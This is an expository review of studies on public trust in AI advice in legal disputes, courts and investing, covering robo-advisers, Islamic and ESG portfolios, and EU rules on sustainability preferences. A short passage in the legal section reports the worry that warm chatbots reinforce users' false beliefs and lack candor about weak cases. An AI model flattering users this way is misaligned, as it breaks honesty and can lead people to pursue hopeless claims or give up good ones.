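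One possible reason is style. *People Trust Legal Advice Generated By Chatgpt More Than A Lawyer* (Press Portal, 2025) reprints the researchers' summary, in which they note that the chatbot used more complex language, while the lawyers wrote more simply but at greater length. Legal-sounding language is a poor guide to whether advice is correct. One question came from someone whose council had rejected a colored metal fence. The chatbot advised complying, but the lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, and that rules on color apply only in special cases such as conservation areas. A client who followed the chatbot's advice might have given up a good case.

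The experiments measured how willing participants said they were to act on the advice, which is closer to reliance than to trust. None of the participants had a real dispute. When the source was hidden, they could judge only the text, not the adviser's honesty or loyalty.

These studies also left out clients' values. Their questions were about what the law says, but clients often have to decide what to do about it. A tenant whose landlord objects to a dog may have a good legal argument and still prefer to avoid conflict, while another would go to court on principle. A legal version of McDougall's value-flexible system would ask about these preferences before recommending a letter or a lawsuit.

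Law also differs from medicine because clients expect an adviser to take their side. A lawyer can share a client's aims without being sycophantic by telling the client privately that the case is weak. A chatbot that lacks candor could encourage a hopeless claim. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) raises the related worry that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce users' false beliefs.

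JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. Some wanted reassurance as well as advice, including one who was "scared about the process" of going to court. Others asked chatbots to explain or check what their own lawyers had told them. Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026) takes this to mean that they would rather trust the AI. But they may only have wanted a second opinion, and just 6 percent of those who used AI relied on it alone.

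### AI in courts and the rules on it

Courts are trying out language models to find relevant law, support drafting, remove names from documents and sort cases, according to *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*. The American criminal justice system also still uses older risk scores. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court held that using one in sentencing did not violate a defendant's right to due process.

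The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges administer justice as high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 without changing them. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments are mostly cosmetic and just buy time. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI was not delayed and has applied since August 2, 2026.

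The law is less strict about systems that advise the public. Kieslich and colleagues explain that it classes a tool that proposes settlements in place of a judge as high-risk, but not a chatbot that answers a citizen's legal questions. Yet bad advice can cause someone to lose a case before it reaches a judge.

Outside the EU's rules, the Council of Europe's convention on AI requires states to prevent uses that undermine judicial independence or access to justice, according to the news site 150sec. The site also reports that a senior British judge warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite cases invented by AI could face criminal sanctions. None of these rules specifies whether a court should equalize false positives or precision. The EU's requirement of human oversight could greatly increase public confidence, but the experiments on human reviewers suggest that people won't notice whether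 the oversight is effective.

### Litigants, judges and the public

Nearly all this evidence comes from bystanders. The responses of people who read about John Smith can show whether the public would regard an AI court as legitimate, but those people didn't face losing a case or going to jail. A litigant has more at stake and usually can't choose another court. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, connect the right to an explanation with the ability to contest a decision. On that view, a defendant needs an explanation that reveals what went wrong, for example that the program counted someone else's conviction, and not just a flowchart that outsiders can follow.

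Judges' trust matters too, because a tool can affect a case only if the judge uses it. American judges often override risk scores, and the scores seem to have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. An override, like the medical teams' disagreements with Watson, may reflect either doubt about the prediction or a different value judgment, in this case about how much risk justifies detention.

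Judges and AI may also decide cases by different standards. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy for the defendant, which is legally irrelevant but influenced the judges. People who want the law to apply equally to likable and unlikable people may therefore trust GPT-4o more, while those who think justice needs some mercy may prefer the judges, even knowing that they departed from the rules.

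## Studies in finance

In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports on a survey that Gallup ran with the brokerage Edward Jones in spring 2026. About three in ten American adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise at managing money, including 3 percent who had a great deal. Among those who had sought financial guidance in the previous year, 18 percent had used AI. Far more adults (79 percent) had at least some confidence in human advisers, but only 32 percent of guidance-seekers had used one.

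The headline of Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) treats a share of the adults who sought guidance as a share of all Americans. About a quarter of adults sought none, so the true share is closer to one in seven.

| Generation | At least some confidence in AI (all adults) | Used AI (guidance-seekers) | Used a financial adviser (guidance-seekers) |
|---|---|---|---|
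| Gen Z | 32% | about 25% | 14% |
| Millennials | 36% | about 25% | 21% |
| Gen X | 27% | 16% | 34% |
| Baby boomers | 15% | 7% | 55% |

The generations with more confidence in AI also use it more, so trust seems to matter. But it can't be the whole explanation, because most people trust human advisers and most guidance-seekers don't hire one. Money is probably a large part of it. Among guidance-seekers, 14 percent of those the pollsters classed as financially stressed used a professional adviser, compared with 60 percent of those classed as financially fulfilled.

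Gallup asked about expertise, so its figures measure performance trust, not moral trust or value similarity. Edward Jones also has a stake in the result because it sells human advice. One of its executives thinks the low trust in AI is good news for advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026).

### Where moral views enter finance

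Some investors refuse to profit from companies they think do harm, such as producers of arms, tobacco or fossil fuels. Others follow religious rules, such as Islamic law's ban on interest, which rules out ordinary bonds and shares in conventional banks. People who accept the same rule can still apply it differently. For example, Islamic standard-setters disagree about how much interest-bearing debt a company may have before Muslims should avoid its shares. Common limits are around 30 or 33 percent of the company's value.

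*The Moral Preferences of Investors*, by Landier, Sastry and colleagues, distinguishes investors who don't want to own companies that conflict with their values from investors who care about the consequences of their investment. This is close to the distinction between deontological and utilitarian reasoning. If both kinds of investor object to tobacco, the first sells the tobacco shares, while the second might keep them and vote for change at shareholder meetings, because selling the shares to somebody else may not stop anyone smoking.

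A bank that scores loan applicants' risk of default faces the same problem as a court that scores defendants. It must choose between rules such as one cutoff for everyone and similar approval rates for each ethnic group, and it can't let each applicant pick. Investing is much better suited to steerable pluralism, because two clients with opposite values can hold different investments.

### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

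A robo-adviser is a program that asks clients about their finances, chooses investments for them and usually manages the money with little human involvement. It typically uses the answers to calculate a risk score, which determines the split between stocks and safer assets. It can then remove investments the client objects to and spread that money over the rest.

Suppose Amina and Ben each invest $12,000 and get the same risk score, which puts 60 percent in stocks. Amina follows Islamic rules, and Ben objects to fossil fuels. In an invented stock market, the program would divide each person's $7,200 of stocks as follows.

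| Industry | Share of the market | Amina | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 30% | $2,700 | $2,400 |
| Health care | 20% | $1,800 | $1,600 |
| Everyday goods | 20% | $1,800 | $1,600 |
| Banks | 15% | 0 | $1,200 |
| Oil and gas | 10% | $900 | 0 |
| Alcohol and tobacco | 5% | 0 | $400 |

Technology is 30 percent of the market. Amina's exclusions leave 80 percent of the market, so technology makes up 37.5 percent of her stocks. Ben's exclusions leave 90 percent, so it makes up about 33 percent of his. Ben can put the other $4,800 in ordinary bonds, but Amina needs a substitute such as sukuk, certificates that pay a share of the income from an asset instead of interest. A company that builds wind farms with borrowed money might be Ben's favorite investment but exceed Amina's limit on debt.

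A robo-adviser doesn't need moral opinions of its own to reflect its clients' values, but it does need to find out what those values are, which is difficult. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* (2026) describes a trial with 10,000 clients of a Chinese robo-adviser, who invested about $21 million during it. Changing the order of the possible answers changed clients' risk scores and how they invested. In an earlier survey of about 3,000 American investors, the order affected answers about preferences and goals but not about age or gender. Questions about values are like those about preferences and goals, so a robo-adviser could record values that partly reflect the layout of its form.

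### Aversion to robo-investing

In *Robo-investment aversion*, Niszczota and Kaszás (2020) ran five experiments with 3,828 people to see whether investors object to algorithms, especially where morality is involved. In the first, participants imagined that either a human manager or an algorithm could exclude companies from their pension fund for moral reasons, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.95 for the human manager and 2.64 for the algorithm.

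Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so participants were unenthusiastic about anyone making moral choices with their pension. Participants weren't told whose morals the manager would follow. People also objected to an algorithm that could put more money into controversial industries, so their resistance wasn't just a dislike of ethical investing.

Three of the experiments compared controversial stocks with ordinary ones. The table gives the preference for humans in standard deviations, where a negative figure means people preferred the algorithm.

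| Task | Controversial stocks | Ordinary stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rate whether the manager may exclude stocks (1,231 people) | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Choose who forecasts prices, with a bonus for picking the more accurate (705 people) | 0.09 | −0.26 |
| Choose who forecasts prices, after learning that both do about equally well (743 people) | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Across all five experiments, people preferred humans to algorithms by 0.39 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But moral controversy did not consistently strengthen this preference. It was weaker for controversial stocks in the first task, stronger in the second and about the same in the third. In the one experiment that paid people for a good choice, participants showed no general aversion to algorithms, perhaps because many expected the algorithm to forecast better.

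Niszczota and Kaszás suggest that investors trust a program to follow a simple instruction such as "no tobacco", but want a human for harder judgments, such as which carmaker behaves worst. This would fit the later finding that people accept AI more readily when it applies moral rules than when it makes moral decisions. However, their explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the forecasting tasks involved no moral judgment beyond the choice of industry. Participants who chose the algorithm also mentioned bias, a moral reason of sorts, eleven times as often as those who chose humans.

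### Matching an adviser to the client's ethics

No study seems to have given investors an AI adviser that matched or opposed their ethics and then measured their trust or how much they invested. The closest experiment concerned investment funds with human managers. For *Value Similarity and Overall Performance*, researchers asked 38 young adults at Toulouse University to rate the importance of six values, including workers' rights and the fight against corruption, from 1 to 5. They then created imaginary funds for each person. A matching fund's social responsibility scores were identical to the person's ratings, while an opposing fund's scores reversed them, so a 5 became a 1. Other funds came with no moral information.

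Participants trusted funds that matched their values more. A fund's past profits affected trust only when participants knew nothing else about it, which counts somewhat against the view that shared values are unimportant when there is evidence of competence. But the funds had made a profit in either six or nine of the past ten years, and 38 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect of that difference on trust.

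The matching also fails to separate shared values from good conduct in general. Someone who thinks all six values are very important would see a matching fund that scored 5 on everything and an opposing fund that scored 1 on everything. That person might trust the first because it behaves better by almost anyone's standards. A cleaner test would compare funds that do equally well overall but on different values, such as one that is excellent on workers' rights and poor on the environment, and one that is the reverse. The researchers found that an ethical label had no effect on trust, so a general claim to be ethical may achieve little.

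Some evidence suggests that tailoring advice can fail to win clients over. In an online experiment with 169 people and a fictitious robo-adviser, Roethke found that personalization lowered their intention to invest. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people made better decisions with a chatbot that accurately accounted for their preferences, but couldn't tell it apart from one that didn't. They also trusted an extroverted chatbot more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. Neither study was specifically about ethics. Clients have no reason to trust an adviser for a match they can't see, but ethical matching might be easier to notice, since they can check their portfolios for oil companies.

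Islamic robo-advisers would be a good place to test whether trust in an AI system's ethics affects adoption. Their clients follow unusually explicit rules, and religious scholars can certify that a portfolio complies with them. Researchers would need to vary the certificate separately from the portfolio, because clients might trust the scholars and care little about the software.

The amount clients invest would be a better measure than a trust rating, but small features of an adviser can change it. The Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) describe a field experiment with clients of a German robo-adviser, in which the share who chose a sustainable portfolio rose from 23 to 36 percent when it was the default. The default didn't depend on what clients valued, so a rise in sustainable investment is weak evidence that an adviser understands its clients, or that they trust it.

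*Nudging ESG Investments via Digital Financial Advising* (Lucarelli, Citi and Pasquino, 2026) found something similar with 708 people in four EU countries. Participants watched a video of a simulated adviser and then divided money between funds. They put more into the sustainable fund when the video ended with an explanation of sustainable investing rather than legal material. Everyone in each group saw the same video, regardless of their values.

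### The EU's duty to ask about values

Since August 2, 2022, EU law has required firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios, including robo-advisers, to ask clients about their "sustainability preferences". *Shaping the Compass?* (Brühl, Radetzky and Stolper) describes the EU as the only jurisdiction with such a rule. Clients can ask for investments in activities that the EU officially lists as green, for investments that meet a broader legal definition of "sustainable", or for products that take account of the main harms companies do to people and the environment. If no product fits, the firm may recommend another only after the client changes the stated preferences, and it must record the change.

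This law is rare in requiring advisers to find out clients' values before recommending anything, much as McDougall wanted for cancer treatment. Brühl and colleagues studied 18,250 advisory meetings at a German savings bank and found that fewer clients stated a preference once asking became compulsory. Only 6.0 percent chose either of the two legal classes of sustainable fund, and 91.8 percent set no minimum share for sustainable investments. Clients who did state a preference received more green recommendations than other clients but were no more likely to follow them.

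Perhaps most clients don't care much, or they don't understand the question. The study can't easily separate these explanations, and it covers one bank. Enthusiasm for sustainable investing has also faded in recent years, so the rule may not have caused the decline.

In *Do advisors respond to investors preferences*, Cauthorn, Eckert and colleagues (2024) used mystery shoppers, who pose as clients, and concluded that making advisers ask about preferences doesn't guarantee that they act on the answers. Brühl and colleagues cite mystery-shopping research in which only about half of the recommended products matched what the shopper had asked for.

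The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a review of 245 firms in May 2026. It found progress, but also firms that asked clients only about the kinds of product they sold. Some treated a client with a general interest in sustainability as having no preference at all. Others used disclaimers that could steer clients' answers, or recommended a product that didn't match a client's preferences before the client had agreed to change them. Software could prevent such early recommendations by pausing until the client decides, but it would also repeat a badly worded question to every client.

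A more basic limit is that the rule covers only one kind of values and defines them in lawmakers' terms. Amina could answer every question truthfully and the adviser would still not know that she avoids interest. Even Ben might be poorly served, because the EU's green list includes nuclear power under certain conditions, and some environmentalists reject nuclear power.

The duty is still in force, but ESMA has asked national regulators to favor dialogue with firms over enforcement, except in clear breaches or cases of mis-selling, while the EU revises the surrounding laws. ESMA expects that reforming the sustainability disclosure rules will require changes to the preference questions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission simplifies transparency rules for sustainable financial products*, the proposed reform would create categories of sustainable product. Products in a category would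 have to put 70 percent of their portfolio into the chosen strategy and exclude certain companies, including tobacco companies and those that violate human rights. That would make the choice simpler for clients, but it would also settle more of the moral questions for them.

Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainable Finance* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on June 24, 2026. The final text depends on talks with the European Parliament. A separate retail investment package, which revises other parts of the rules on advice, is further along. In its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the European Commission expected final votes in the last quarter of 2026 and expected the rules to apply from July 2029.

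The Commission also wants pension funds to ask members about their sustainability preferences, though the trade publication IPE expects opposition from lawmakers who want less regulation. Acting on the answers would be harder than asking, because many members may share one portfolio. A robo-adviser can give Amina and Ben separate portfolios, but if they belong to a pension scheme that pools their money, its managers have to decide for both of them whether to keep investing in the oil companies.
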